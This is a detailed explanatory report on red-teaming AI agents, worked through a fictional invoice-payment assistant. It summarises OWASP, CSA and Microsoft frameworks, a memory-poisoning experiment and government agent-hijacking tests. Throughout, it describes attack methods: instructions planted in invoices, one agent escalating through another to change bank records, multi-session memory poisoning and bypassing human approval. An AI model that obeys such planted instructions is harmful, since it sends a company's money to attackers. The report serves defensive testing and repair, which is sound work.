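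In *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development*, Kalin, Noever and Ciolino (2021) proposed adding roles instead of merging them. They put the people who build a model in a yellow team, separate from the red and blue teams. An orange team teaches the builders how attackers work, a green team builds known defences into new models, and a purple team turns the red team's attacks into defences. A person can belong to more than one team, and in a small organisation one person could do the orange team's job.

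They did not test the proposal, and a company that runs one invoice assistant may not have a suitable employee for each colour. The yellow team is still a useful idea. Ren and colleagues found that the blue team often consisted of the developers who had trained the model. Those developers know best how to repair it, but they also have the most to lose if the design is found to be wrong. Naming the builder's role separately at least makes that conflict of interest visible.

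### What secrecy costs

A blind test is the only way to find out whether the defenders would notice an attack they don't expect. It tests the alerts, the people who read them, and what those people do next. If the blue team knows the red team will attack on Tuesday, a good result shows only that the defenders can recognise an attack when they are looking for one.

Separating the roles means the defenders learn about flaws later. If the testers exploit a flaw in the first week of a twelve-week attack phase, the blue team may have to wait about fifteen weeks for the explanation, because the phase has eleven weeks left and the report can take up to four more. To limit the effect of this delay, TIBER-EU lets the control team start repairing a critical vulnerability during the test, provided it doesn't alert the defenders. When the teams work jointly, the person who can fix the flaw hears about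 it the same day.

Blind tests also produce very little data for the effort. The same trick can surprise the defenders only once, and a bank tested every three years gets about three results in a decade. Each test gives one measurement of the time to first detection, which depends on who was on duty and how busy they were. A joint exercise can repeat an attack hundreds of times.

The three-year interval is a particular problem for AI agents because the underlying model may change several times between tests. A result about the agent's behaviour will therefore go out of date sooner than a result about whether anybody reads the alerts. This is a reason to use blind tests mainly for examining people and procedures, and joint tests for the model.

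It makes more sense for the teams to work jointly during development and run a blind test once the agent has defences worth measuring. A blind test of an agent that nobody has yet tried to defend will show that the attack works and that nobody noticed, which the company could have learned more easily. After the blind test, the teams should return to joint work, as the EU rules require.

### The invoice assistant, first blind and then joint

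Suppose the company is using the invoice assistant and wants to know whether anyone would notice a planted change of bank account. The finance director and the head of IT form the control team and hire an outside tester as the red team. The clerk who approves large payments and the administrator who receives the payment alerts are the blue team, and nobody tells them about the exercise.

To avoid involving a real supplier, the control team enters a fictitious one in the register, with orders that match the invoices the tester will send. A colleague of the tester answers the supplier's listed phone number. The new bank account in the emails belongs to the company, so any money paid can be returned. The rules of engagement allow at most 20 emails and 10,000 euros. If the clerk or the administrator is about to call the police, the control team steps in.

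In the blind part, the tester sends 20 invoices with planted instructions over ten working days. Six of the invoices lead the assistant to request a payment to the wrong account. The payment system executes five of these requests, the first on day 2, because each is for less than 1,000 euros. The other request, for 1,400 euros, reaches the clerk on day 8. She phones the supplier, learns that it has not changed banks, and refuses the payment. Two of the five wrong payments go out between her discovery and day 10, when the administrator suspends the assistant's access to payments.

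The company now has several measurements:

- **Attack success rate:** 30% if the company counts wrong requests, and 25% if it counts money sent.
- **Detection:** one wrong request out of six, found by a person and not by an alert.
- **Time to detection:** six working days after the first wrong payment.
- **Time to containment:** two more working days.

The success rates are rough, since with five payments from 20 emails the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 49%. The two days before the suspension deserve more attention, because the company lost money after an employee had recognised the fraud.

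In the joint part, the control team tells the clerk and the administrator what happened, and the tester goes through every email with them. The ECB suggests some people will still be defensive, which is understandable after two weeks of unannounced attacks. It helps if the tester begins with the payment the clerk stopped.

The ECB's guidance distinguishes several ways a defence can fail, and they need different repairs. The attack may have left no trace in the logs. The logs may have recorded the attack, but no alert went off. An alert may have gone off, but nobody handled it properly. The defenders may have responded without effect, or closed the route too late to stop the attackers from reaching their goal.

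The teams compare the tester's list with the assistant's traces and the payment records. Three of the wrong payments appear in the logs, but no rule raises an alert for a new account. The other two triggered an alert for an unusual amount, but it went to a shared mailbox that the administrator rarely opens. The assistant also saved the false account in its notes, and no log shows who or what changed them. The clerk acted correctly, but she could refuse only the payment in front of her and had to wait for the administrator to stop the rest.

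The company makes the payment system reject accounts missing from the supplier register. The company also records every change to the notes, sends the alerts to the clerk, and lets her suspend the assistant's payments herself. The administrator removes the false account from the notes. The tester then sends 200 invoices with planted instructions, mixed with 200 legitimate ones, to a test copy with dummy payments.

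This time the teams count the wrong payments that go through, the attacks that produce both a log entry and an alert, and the legitimate invoices that the new checks delay. They also measure the hours between the tester's explanation and a working repair. If none of the 200 attacks gets money out, the company can be 95% confident that the success rate for that mix of emails is below about 1.5%. The tester then tries to find an attack that doesn't need a new account, such as an inflated amount or a request to change the register itself.

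During the joint part, the clerk knows that half of the invoices are forged, so none of these figures measures whether she would spot one on an ordinary working day. To find that out, the control team has to wait a few months and surprise her again with a different fraud. It can then check whether the company still needs six days to notice and two more to stop the payments.

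## The attacker's work step by step: OWASP's red-teaming manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides a red team's work into eight phases. In the first three, the team works out which attacks are worth trying. The attacks start in the fourth, and afterwards the team measures the damage, reports it and helps to repair the flaws.

On 1 July, NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, announced version 1.0 but also called it a draft open for public comment. OWASP dates the published version 1.0 to 20 October 2026. The manual presents the work in the order a team does it, whereas its predecessor, OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), sorted it by what testers examine (the model, the implementation, the infrastructure and the behaviour of the running system).

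NeuralTrust describes the phases as they stood in the July draft. OWASP lists the same eight phases for the published version under slightly different names, though it may have changed details within them. The purposes in the table come from NeuralTrust, and the skills and outputs are partly inferred from those purposes.

| Phase | Purpose | Main skill | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | Set objectives, pick the team, agree the rules of engagement | Turning a business worry into a testable goal | A test plan that the owner has approved |
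| Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Learn how the target works and defends itself | Patient observation, knowledge of how models differ | A profile of the target |
| Surface mapping | Find every point where somebody can reach or influence the system | Reading software designs and permissions | A map and a list of attacks to try |
| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks | Writing manipulative content, conventional hacking | Working attacks, with their traces |
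| Persistence and escalation | See whether a compromise lasts and whether it reaches forbidden actions | Testing across sessions, logins and agents | A list of lasting changes and extra powers gained |
| Post-exploitation and impact | Measure the harm | Knowledge of the business, reading records after an incident | A severity rating for each finding |
| Evaluation and reporting | Score the results so that others can reproduce them | Statistics, clear writing | A report with rates and steps to reproduce |
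| Post-engagement and remediation | Turn attacks into defences | Software engineering, working with the blue team | Repairs, alerts and permanent tests |

Few people have all of these skills. For agents that search stored documents, OWASP AI Exchange adds search engineering to the usual skills in machine learning and conventional hacking, because many failures in these agents come from wrong access rights or faulty file readers. The red-teaming guide from Japan AISI, a government institute for AI safety, lists an "AI system expert" as a separate role.

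OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* separates the two kinds of expertise more sharply. It says conventional red teams test whether an attacker can get into a system, while AI red teams test whether an attacker can get the system to act against its own constraints. On this account, an AI red teamer does not run port scans, which look for network services that an outsider can reach. That is poor advice for agents. Someone on the team should run port scans, because an attacker who finds an unprotected tool server can bypass the model altogether.

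OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compared human-guided and autonomous AI attacks on live targets and found that both reduced, but did not eliminate, the expertise an attacker needed.

### Planning, reconnaissance and mapping

Suppose the invoice company has made the repairs from its two-week exercise, so the payment system now rejects any account not in the supplier register. The company then builds a second agent, the records agent, to update the register. When a supplier's email mentions a new address, the invoice assistant passes the change to the records agent, which enters it. The records agent's standing instructions require it to get the clerk's confirmation before changing a bank account. Before connecting the two agents to real payments, the company hires a red team to attack a test copy.

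In the planning phase, the company and the testers agree on one goal, which is to get money sent to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. OWASP AI Exchange recommends pursuing such a goal across several sessions and attack paths. This approach suits agents because each step of a theft may look harmless when a team tests it separately.

The two sides also set coverage criteria, which specify the parts of the system to test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. If they set these later, a team that ran out of time could call whatever it had finished a full test. OWASP AI Exchange counts gaps in coverage as findings, so the final report has to list them. If nobody tested the scanned invoices, for example, the company should be able to learn that from the report, even if the testers found no serious flaws.

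Before attacking, the testers request a legitimate change of bank account and check that the clerk receives a question about it. OWASP AI Exchange recommends trying each control under normal conditions first. Otherwise a team cannot tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

In the reconnaissance phase, the testers learn what they can from outside. According to NeuralTrust, they can sometimes infer which family of models an agent uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests, which lets them start with attacks that have worked on that family. In this example, a tester emails the company, posing as a supplier that has moved offices. An automatic reply confirms that the company has updated its records, so the testers now know that an outsider's email can change the register.

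The company could have given the red team its design documents instead, which would make sense if it mainly wants to find flaws. Reconnaissance from outside is worth the effort when the company also wants to know how much a stranger could discover.

In the mapping phase, the testers draw the route from email to payment and mark the trust boundaries, which are the points where information passes into a part of the system with more authority. One boundary lies between the supplier's email and the assistant's context, and another lies between the two agents. The second looks more promising to attack because the records agent sees only the assistant's request, not the original email, and the request looks the same whether an employee or a stranger prompted it.

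### Four layers to test

When testers turn the map into a list of attacks, they need a way to check that they haven't missed a whole class of attack. OWASP AI Exchange divides an agent into four layers for this purpose.

An attacker can target four parts of an agent system. The first is the model's reasoning, where the attacker uses planted instructions to change what the agent is trying to do. The second is tool execution, where the attacker looks for tool calls the agent should not be able to make, or changes the details of permitted ones. The third is infrastructure, including passwords, keys, gateways that control access, and logs. OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking that an agent under attack cannot suppress or alter its own logs. The fourth is communication between agents, where the attacker tampers with messages or sends them under a false identity.

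To test the tool layer without the model, the testers use the records agent's login to send a change of bank account directly to the register's software. The software accepts the change without notifying the clerk. The rule that she must confirm such changes exists only in the records agent's standing instructions, so the software does not enforce it.

One attempt is enough to establish this, because ordinary software generally gives the same answer to the same request. The test took a few minutes and needed no clever writing. But it does not show that an outsider, who has no such login, can exploit the flaw. To show that, the testers have to get a request through both agents.

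### What the Cloud Security Alliance adds

The four layers show where to look but give few instructions for particular threats. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), released on 28 May, is more detailed. OWASP AI Exchange, which collaborated on the guide, recommends it as the main method for structured exercises on agents. The guide has twelve threat categories. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (2025), each category includes test set-ups, goals, metrics and suggested mitigations.

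The table gives one invented test for each category.

| Category | A test at the invoice company |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and control hijacking | Send the assistant commands from a login that should have no authority over it |
| Checker out of the loop | Make the clerk unavailable and see whether large payments wait for her |
| Critical system interaction | Check whether either agent can reach the warehouse's door and heating controls |
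| Goal and instruction manipulation | Lead the assistant away from its task through a series of harmless-looking requests |
| Hallucination exploitation | Refer to an order that does not exist and see whether an invented answer leads to a payment |
| Impact chain and blast radius | Take over one agent's login and list every system that it opens |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Put a false entry in the supplier register and see whether anybody notices |
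| Memory and context manipulation | Plant a false note and look for its effects in later sessions |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Send the records agent a message that claims to come from the assistant |
| Resource and service exhaustion | Send an invoice that keeps the two agents passing messages back and forth |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Replace a tool with an altered copy and see whether any check detects it |
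| Untraceability | Look for a way to pay an invoice that leaves no record of which agent acted |

Some of these threats are easy to forget. A team that concentrates on planted instructions might never ask what happens when the clerk is on holiday, but an agent that pays whenever its checker doesn't answer is dangerous even without an attacker.

Some of the guide's tests are specific. Snyk's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2025), an article by a company that sells a tool for such tests, describes one for temporary permissions. The testers give the agent a task that needs extra rights, then check that it loses those rights as soon as it finishes. In another, they compromise one agent and use its valid login to give orders to the others.

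The guide also provides metrics for the defence. As summarised in *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, these include the time taken to detect and block unauthorised access, the time taken to contain a flaw, and the number of undetected malicious actions. A red team can collect these figures during its attacks and give them to the blue team, which would otherwise learn only that an attack had worked.

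The categories overlap a good deal. An attack that changes a bank account through the records agent involves manipulated goals, a poisoned register and one agent exploiting another. A team that counts findings by category may therefore count one flaw three times. The categories work better as a checklist for finding attacks the team has not tried.

The guide leaves out threat modelling, which means deciding which attackers and attacks matter for a particular system. The Alliance covers that in a separate framework called MAESTRO. The guide's process has four phases (preparation, execution, analysis and reporting) and ends with a report that recommends fixes. The OWASP manual adds a phase for using the findings, which seems the better place to stop because organisations have often left red-team reports unread.

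### Exploitation, persistence and impact

NeuralTrust describes many attacks for the exploitation phase, including planted instructions, jailbreaks, poisoned documents, and content hidden in images, audio or generated code. It also notes that the manual's appendix features a jailbreak that NeuralTrust invented, so its enthusiasm for the manual is not impartial. For the invoice company, hidden text in images is worth testing because many suppliers send scans.

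OWASP AI Exchange gives a procedure for testing a system against planted instructions. The team collects known attacks, sets aside any whose success the company would accept, and adapts the rest to the system. It pairs each attack with an automatic check for success where it can. It then sends the attacks by the same route as real messages, so that the test includes the filters. It also varies the wording and format of the attacks to see how easily an attacker could get past those filters.

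For stored documents, OWASP AI Exchange recommends confirming that the planted text reaches the model before judging how the model responds. The same check is useful for emails. If the company's file reader drops the hidden text from a scan, the attack will fail every time, and the testers might conclude that the model resisted text it never received.

The testers run each of three attacks 50 times, restoring the test copy to a clean state after every run. The first attack, meant to inflate the amount of an invoice, never works. The second, meant to make the assistant add a misleading sentence to its summary for the employee, works 30 times. The third, meant to change a supplier's bank account through the records agent, works 4 times.

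OWASP recommends recording how far an injection got and what it made possible, even when it didn't fully succeed. In 19 of the 50 runs, the assistant passed the bank change to the records agent. The records agent asked the clerk for confirmation in 15 of those runs. In the other 4, the successful attacks, it changed the register without asking. The assistant let through more than a third of the attacks, so the company was relying heavily on the records agent and the clerk to stop them.

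In the persistence and escalation phase, which follows one of the successful runs, the testers delete the hostile email and open a new session. They submit an honest invoice from the same supplier. The assistant looks up the supplier's account, finds the false number and requests a payment to it. The payment system executes the request because the false account is now in the register. Clearing the assistant's notes would not help, since the false number is in the company's official records.

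The attack also counts as escalation, because the assistant has no permission to edit the register but got an agent with that permission to make the edit.

For the impact phase, OWASP AI Exchange names four factors for judging severity:

- how much the agent can do without a person's approval
- whether the effect lasts beyond the session
- whether it can spread to other agents
- whether anybody can reverse it

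The changed bank account is serious on all four counts. Payments up to 1,000 euros need no approval, the false entry stays until somebody corrects it, the attack has already passed from one agent to another, and the company may not get the money back. The misleading summary is a nuisance that the employee can correct by opening the invoice. Ranking by success rate would put the summary first, because that attack succeeds 60% of the time and the bank account change only 8%, and the developers might spend their week fixing the less serious problem.

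OWASP AI Exchange gives no weights for these factors, so two teams could rate the same flaw differently. It warns against dismissing rare outcomes with a high impact, and recommends considering the defenders' response when an attack succeeds but sets off an alert. At the invoice company, an alert that reaches the clerk in an hour is useful if payments leave overnight, but does almost nothing if they leave within seconds.

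### Reporting a rate

Because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, the testers have to report the number of attempts, the number of successes, and how high the true success rate could still be. If they write only that "the amount attack failed", they could mislead the company, even though the attack did fail in all 50 runs.

If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is (1 − p)^50. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.058, or about 6%. If the true rate were higher than that, a team would get 50 failures in a row less than 5% of the time.

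A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n runs without a success, which here is 3/50, or 6%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is roughly −3. Testers can also use the rule to plan how many runs they need. A limit of 1%, for example, will take about 300 runs without a success.

Even 50 failures in a row are compatible with an attack that would work for a criminal who kept sending forged invoices.

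What the limit means depends on what the testers repeated. Fifty runs of one email give a limit for that email, and a different wording might work far more often. If the testers instead run fifty different emails once each, the limit applies to that mixture, and they learn little about any one email. If the budget allows, it is better to try many wordings first and then repeat the most promising ones.

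For the bank-account attack, the report should list 4 successes in 50 runs (8%), with a plausible range of about 2% to 19%. It should also include the steps to reproduce the attack and the versions of the model, instructions and tools. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing with the same versions, permissions and settings as the live system, because the success rate may not apply to a different setup.

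NeuralTrust mentions several further measures in the manual, including pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the bank-account attack's true success rate is 8%, ten attempts have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. This figure is often more useful to managers than the single-attempt rate, because an attacker seldom stops after one email.

Two other measures describe the defences. Recall is the share of attacks a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages it flags as attacks.

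NeuralTrust presents this scoring as a way to keep results valid across model updates. The team can reuse the method after an update, but it has to measure the rates again.

### Remediation

In the last phase, the red team hands its successful attacks to the people who can stop them. According to NeuralTrust, the manual pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it. The attack also becomes a regression test that runs automatically whenever developers prepare a new version, to check that the old flaw has not come back.

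The invoice company changes the register's software so that it rejects a new bank account until the clerk confirms it on a separate screen. The blue team adds an alert for any request to add an account that started with a supplier's email. The developers add the testers' emails to the automatic tests. The testers run the bank-account attack another 50 times, and it fails every time.

How much this proves depends on the success rate before the repair. If it was 8%, there was about a 1.5% chance that all 50 attempts would fail even without a repair (0.92^50). If it was 2%, at the bottom of the plausible range, that chance was about 36%. By the rule of three, the new success rate could still be as high as 6%.

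The testers also send the bank change straight to the register's software again, using the records agent's login, and the software now refuses it. This result doesn't depend on how either model responds to an email, so the company can rely on it much more than on the 50 failures. The company should still keep the emails as regression tests, because they cover the whole route and a later change could open another way into the register.

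The repair makes more depend on the clerk. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing whether urgent wording, confusion or fatigue can get a bad request past a person who would normally refuse it. In the first round, the records agent asked her about 15 false bank changes in 50 runs. The testers don't yet know whether she would phone the supplier about the fifteenth such request if they all came in one morning.

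## What a year of testing deployed agents found: Microsoft's red team

A red team that follows OWASP's manual still has to decide which attacks to spend the most time on. Microsoft's AI Red Team, an in-house group that also publishes a free attack tool called PyRIT, has compiled a list of ways agents fail. It revised the list after a year of attacking deployed agents.

### The first version

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025 by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes 27 failure modes, or ways an agent can go wrong. They interviewed outside developers of agents and consulted groups across Microsoft, including some that were building agents. They also attacked existing systems, reviewed code and threat models, and talked to researchers about designs still in development.

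According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the red-team findings behind its list of failure modes came from the company's own agents. A year later, Microsoft called this version "largely forward-looking". That seems fair, since it illustrates almost every failure with an invented scenario and includes an experiment only for memory poisoning.

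Bryan and colleagues separate security failures from safety failures. In a security failure, the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example because an attacker changes the agent's goal. A safety failure harms users or society and may involve no attacker. One of their examples is an agent that schedules meetings to suit staff in the United States and gives everyone else bad working hours.

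They also separate ten "novel" failures, which occur only in agents, from 17 that occur in other AI systems too but matter more in agents. In one novel failure, an attacker adds ten agents to a group that decides by consensus, and all ten vote the same way. The 17 include indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-domain prompt injection or XPIA. Bryan and colleagues thought it might be the most significant failure, because agents read so much outside material and an injection can lead to other failures.

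### An email assistant with a poisoned memory

For the memory-poisoning experiment, Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could reply to an email, ignore it or notify its user. The model also chose what to store in memory and when to read from it, without anyone's approval.

The researchers first sent the assistant an email that looked like an ordinary work question but contained an instruction to forward later correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. They then tested it with 30 emails, ten for each of the three actions. The ten that called for a reply all concerned internal code, so those ten should trigger the stored instruction.

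The attack succeeded on 4 of those 10 emails. On the other 6, the assistant replied without checking its memory. The researchers then rewrote its standing instructions, telling it to search its memory before answering any email and to save new information relevant to the user's work. After this change, it checked its memory every time, and the attack succeeded on more than 80% of emails.

A sensible developer might well write those new instructions, because an assistant is more useful when it consults its notes. But the instructions also roughly doubled the attack's success rate.

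With only ten attempts, four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and Bryan and colleagues don't give the number of attempts behind the second figure. The explanation is better supported than the rates, because the researchers could see that the failed attacks were the ones where the assistant had not looked in its memory. The experiment measured how often the assistant acted on a poisoned memory, but it doesn't show much about how often a hostile email gets into the memory. The test assistant also had no checks on what it could store, so a product with such checks might do much better.

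The poisoned assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a company that only checked whether the assistant did its job would have found nothing wrong.

Attackers have also used memory poisoning in real attacks. SecurityBrief UK reports that Microsoft's Defender security team identified a fraudulent campaign in which several actors poisoned an AI assistant's memory to influence its later responses.

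### Seven additions

Microsoft published the second version of its taxonomy in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the revision, three of which concern changes in the technology.

The first reason is the rapid spread of open-source software for building agents. One framework, OpenClaw, appeared in January 2026. A security audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons, including programs that posed as trading bots and stole login details. The second reason is the growth of MCP. In 2025, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software. The third is that companies had begun to use agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, which the first version barely covered. The fourth is the red team's twelve months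 of attacks on deployed agents.

The table defines the seven failure modes that Microsoft added, with an invented example of each for the invoice assistant.

| Failure mode | What it means | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component, such as a tool description or a prompt template, contains hostile instructions in ordinary language | A new currency converter comes with a description that tells the assistant to add a "conversion fee" to each payment |
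| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal, without taking over the whole agent | An email turns "pay this invoice if it matches" into "clear this supplier's balance", so disputed invoices get paid too |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent gives a false identity or exaggerates its permissions, and the agent that assigns the work doesn't check | The assistant tells the records agent that it is acting for the clerk, and the records agent changes a supplier's details |
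| Computer-use visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for an agent that reads the screen | The assistant fetches an invoice from a supplier's website, where text too small for an employee to read sends it to another page |
| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a session biases later steps, though no single step sets off a control | A morning email describes all rush orders as agreed by phone, and in the afternoon the assistant pays for one that nobody ordered |
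| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way tools connect to the agent, for example with a hostile server that overrides a trusted one | A parcel-tracking server supplies text that changes how the assistant uses the payment tool |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions, memory or approval rules | A stranger asks how payments work, and the assistant's reply mentions the 1,000-euro limit |

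Session context contamination resembles memory poisoning, but the planted information sits in the current session's context and needn't reach the stored notes. Removing it would therefore require starting a new session rather than clearing the notes.

Some of the categories overlap because the list mixes ways into a system with things an attacker does once inside. For example, a poisoned tool description that arrives through MCP belongs under both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse, and its effect may be goal hijacking.

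### The old failures did most of the damage

In the year after the first version was published, the failures that Microsoft's testers exploited most often all came from the list of existing problems. Press coverage of that version had focused on the new ones. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025) reported at least ten new classes of failure, including rogue agents that attackers insert into a system and hostile agents that impersonate legitimate ones.

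Bypassing human approval steps was the failure mode the testers exploited most consistently, and Microsoft rates its frequency "very high". Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning both occurred at "high frequency", and the testers often combined them. The testers got into systems most reliably by planting content in outside material.

Two of the seven additions also appear in the findings. Microsoft describes session context contamination, like attacks that escalate in small steps, as highly effective and hard to detect. In many of the most damaging attacks, the testers first had to learn how the system worked, which they often did by asking it. In several engagements, an outside message led to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after someone had started the agent.

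Suppose a tester plays a dishonest supplier of the invoice company. The payment system now rejects unknown bank accounts, so the tester tries to get the company to overpay into the supplier's real one. He emails to ask why an earlier invoice was delayed, and learns from the reply that the amount differed from the order and the assistant had no note explaining the difference. In his next email he mentions an agreed surcharge of 15%, which the assistant saves as a note. A month later he invoices for 15% more than the order. The assistant finds the note, treats the difference as explained and requests the payment.

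This attack combines disclosure, prompt injection and memory poisoning. The first email contains a reasonable question, the second a claim that might be true, and the third an invoice in the correct format. The company would have to connect all three to detect the attack. Microsoft says that detecting session contamination requires analysis of behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems it tested lacked. Even that would not be enough here, because the attack runs across several sessions.

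### Why a test of the model would miss this

If the testers sent the surcharge email to the invoice assistant's model alone, they would probably get a polite acknowledgement, which no scorer would mark as a failure. The harm comes from the harness storing the claim and the payment system accepting the result a month later.

Microsoft also names inter-agent trust escalation as a failure that such tests can't find. Whether the records agent accepts a false identity depends partly on whether its software checks credentials. A model that never misstates its own identity doesn't protect against an attacker who can send messages under another agent's name.

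In the email experiment, Bryan and colleagues used GPT-4o in both rounds and changed only the assistant's standing instructions, yet the success rate rose from 40% to over 80%. A score for GPT-4o alone could not have predicted both results. Microsoft concludes that testers should run multi-step attacks through complete tasks, as OWASP AI Exchange also recommends.

### High frequency of what?

Microsoft's post doesn't report how many systems the testers attacked, how often they tried each attack or how often it worked. "High frequency" could mean that an attack succeeded in most engagements, succeeded in most attempts or made up a large share of the findings. A team that tries 200 planted emails against each of ten agents, and succeeds once against each, has a success rate of 100% by engagement but 0.5% by attempt.

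The frequencies also depend on what the testers chose to try. Nearly every agent reads outside text, so the testers could try indirect prompt injection on almost all of them, but they could use visual attacks only on agents that look at a screen. Visual attacks might therefore rank low in a count of findings even if they worked every time.

Microsoft says the findings confirmed some of the first version's predictions and falsified others, but it doesn't identify the falsified ones in its post. This is a pity, because a company with limited time would benefit from knowing which attacks it can worry about less.

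The post also does not name the systems tested. The first version drew on tests of Microsoft's own agents, and the second probably does too, since an in-house red team works mostly on its employer's products. The results may therefore reflect design habits that Microsoft's teams share. An agent built elsewhere, with a different kind of memory or approval step, could have other weaknesses.

Outsiders can do more with a report that names the affected product than with one that mentions only "several engagements", because customers can tell whether they use the product. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that researchers had found a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Customers who read that could ask Microsoft whether the flaw had exposed them.

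Microsoft sells agents, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate how easily they fail. But it also sells security software, and alarming findings help to sell that.

Where Microsoft's list agrees with OWASP's list of ten risks for agents, the agreement adds less support than it would if the lists were independent, because the same people may have influenced both. Microsoft reports that Bryan and Daniel Jones, both members of its AI Red Team, sat on an expert review board for OWASP's work on agents.

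Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* summarises Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which includes figures on real attacks from 90 days of records from AI systems running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Malicious links passed through the output of models and tools made up 52% of observed attack activity, jailbreaks and similar attempts 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and login details 10%.

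These percentages measure what attackers tried and Microsoft noticed, while the red team describes what worked for skilled testers, so the percentages don't confirm or contradict the red team's ranking. An attack that is hard to detect, such as session context contamination, will rarely appear in the Azure figures even if criminals use it often. A company could reasonably use the Azure figures to decide which alerts it needs today and the red team's findings to work out what those alerts would miss.

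### What Microsoft recommends

Much of Microsoft's advice is to move decisions from the model to ordinary software. Bryan and colleagues had already recommended a separate identity for every agent, fixed limits on which tools it can use in which circumstances, and logs that show which component did what.

For memory, the red team suggests requiring outside approval for every update, restricting which components can read and write it, and controlling the format of what it stores. Controlling the format may be the easiest way to protect the invoice assistant. If a note about a supplier can contain only a billing interval and a contact name, it has no room for a surcharge or an instruction. However, the assistant could no longer record that a supplier closes in August. Requiring approval for every note would let the assistant keep recording such details, but would give the clerk many more requests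 to check.

The second version adds four groups of measures:

- **Outside components:** Keep an inventory of every tool, MCP server, prompt template and tool description that the agent uses. Check where each one came from, scan the descriptions for hidden instructions, and fix the versions so that nothing changes unnoticed.
- **Messages between agents:** In high-risk systems, make agents prove their identity cryptographically, and never grant extra permissions because an agent says it has a certain role.
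- **Human approval:** Let fixed rules decide when to ask a person, build the request from the actual tool calls, and demand stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse.
- **Long sessions:** Record where each piece of context came from, separate trusted instructions from retrieved text, and limit how much outside content can accumulate in one session.

The last group would be easy to apply at the invoice company, which could start a new session for each supplier. An email from one supplier could then influence another's payment only if it reached the notes. The work of an agent that spends all day on one research task is harder to split into separate sessions.

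Microsoft's post gives no success rates from before and after these measures, so they are best read as the testers' informed opinion of what would have made their work harder. Bryan and colleagues also report no tests of their two suggestions for the email assistant, approving new memories and checking stored ones before use.

Microsoft warns that inventories and identity checks are hard to add to a finished system. The invoice company, with two agents and a handful of tools, could still add them in a few days.

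### Using the list without the frequencies

Microsoft describes the taxonomy as a tool for threat modelling and warns against treating it as a compliance checklist. A team can use it without knowing how often Microsoft's testers succeeded, by asking whether each failure mode can happen in its own system, under what conditions, and whether any control would prevent or detect it.

At the invoice company, the assistant doesn't operate a screen, so the team crosses out the computer-use row and notes that it must come back if anybody gives the assistant a web browser. The assistant does answer suppliers, so for the disclosure row the team checks what its replies reveal and finds that no control limits them. The red team can then test the replies directly, and the blue team can restrict them to a few standard messages.

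The company should set its priorities by how much damage each failure could do to it. Microsoft ranks approval steps first, but the invoice assistant pays anything up to 1,000 euros without approval. A flaw in the automatic checks could therefore cost the company money without the clerk seeing a request.

All seven additions concern security, so a team that tests only the new categories will miss the safety failures in the first version. One of those failures is an organisation's gradual loss of knowledge. Bryan and colleagues imagine a company that hands its financial records to an agent, loses access when the provider goes out of business, and finds that nobody remembers how to produce the accounts. A conventional red team would probably not look for this, because there is no attacker. The invoice company could test for it by switching the assistant off for a week and asking the clerk to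 pay the suppliers herself.

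## What many attackers find: public competitions and government tests

Microsoft's red team ranked the failures it exploited but did not publish how many attacks it tried. Government institutes and the organisers of public competitions do publish these counts, so their results give a better idea of how much an attacker gains from trying again and from having thousands of other people try too.

### New attacks on the same model

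In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of "agent hijacking", its name for indirect prompt injection that leads an agent to do harm. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used AgentDojo, a free benchmark from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary task from its user and then reads data containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the benchmark also measures whether the agent can still do its ordinary work.

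CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most models. The strongest of the benchmark's own attacks worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random part of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings.

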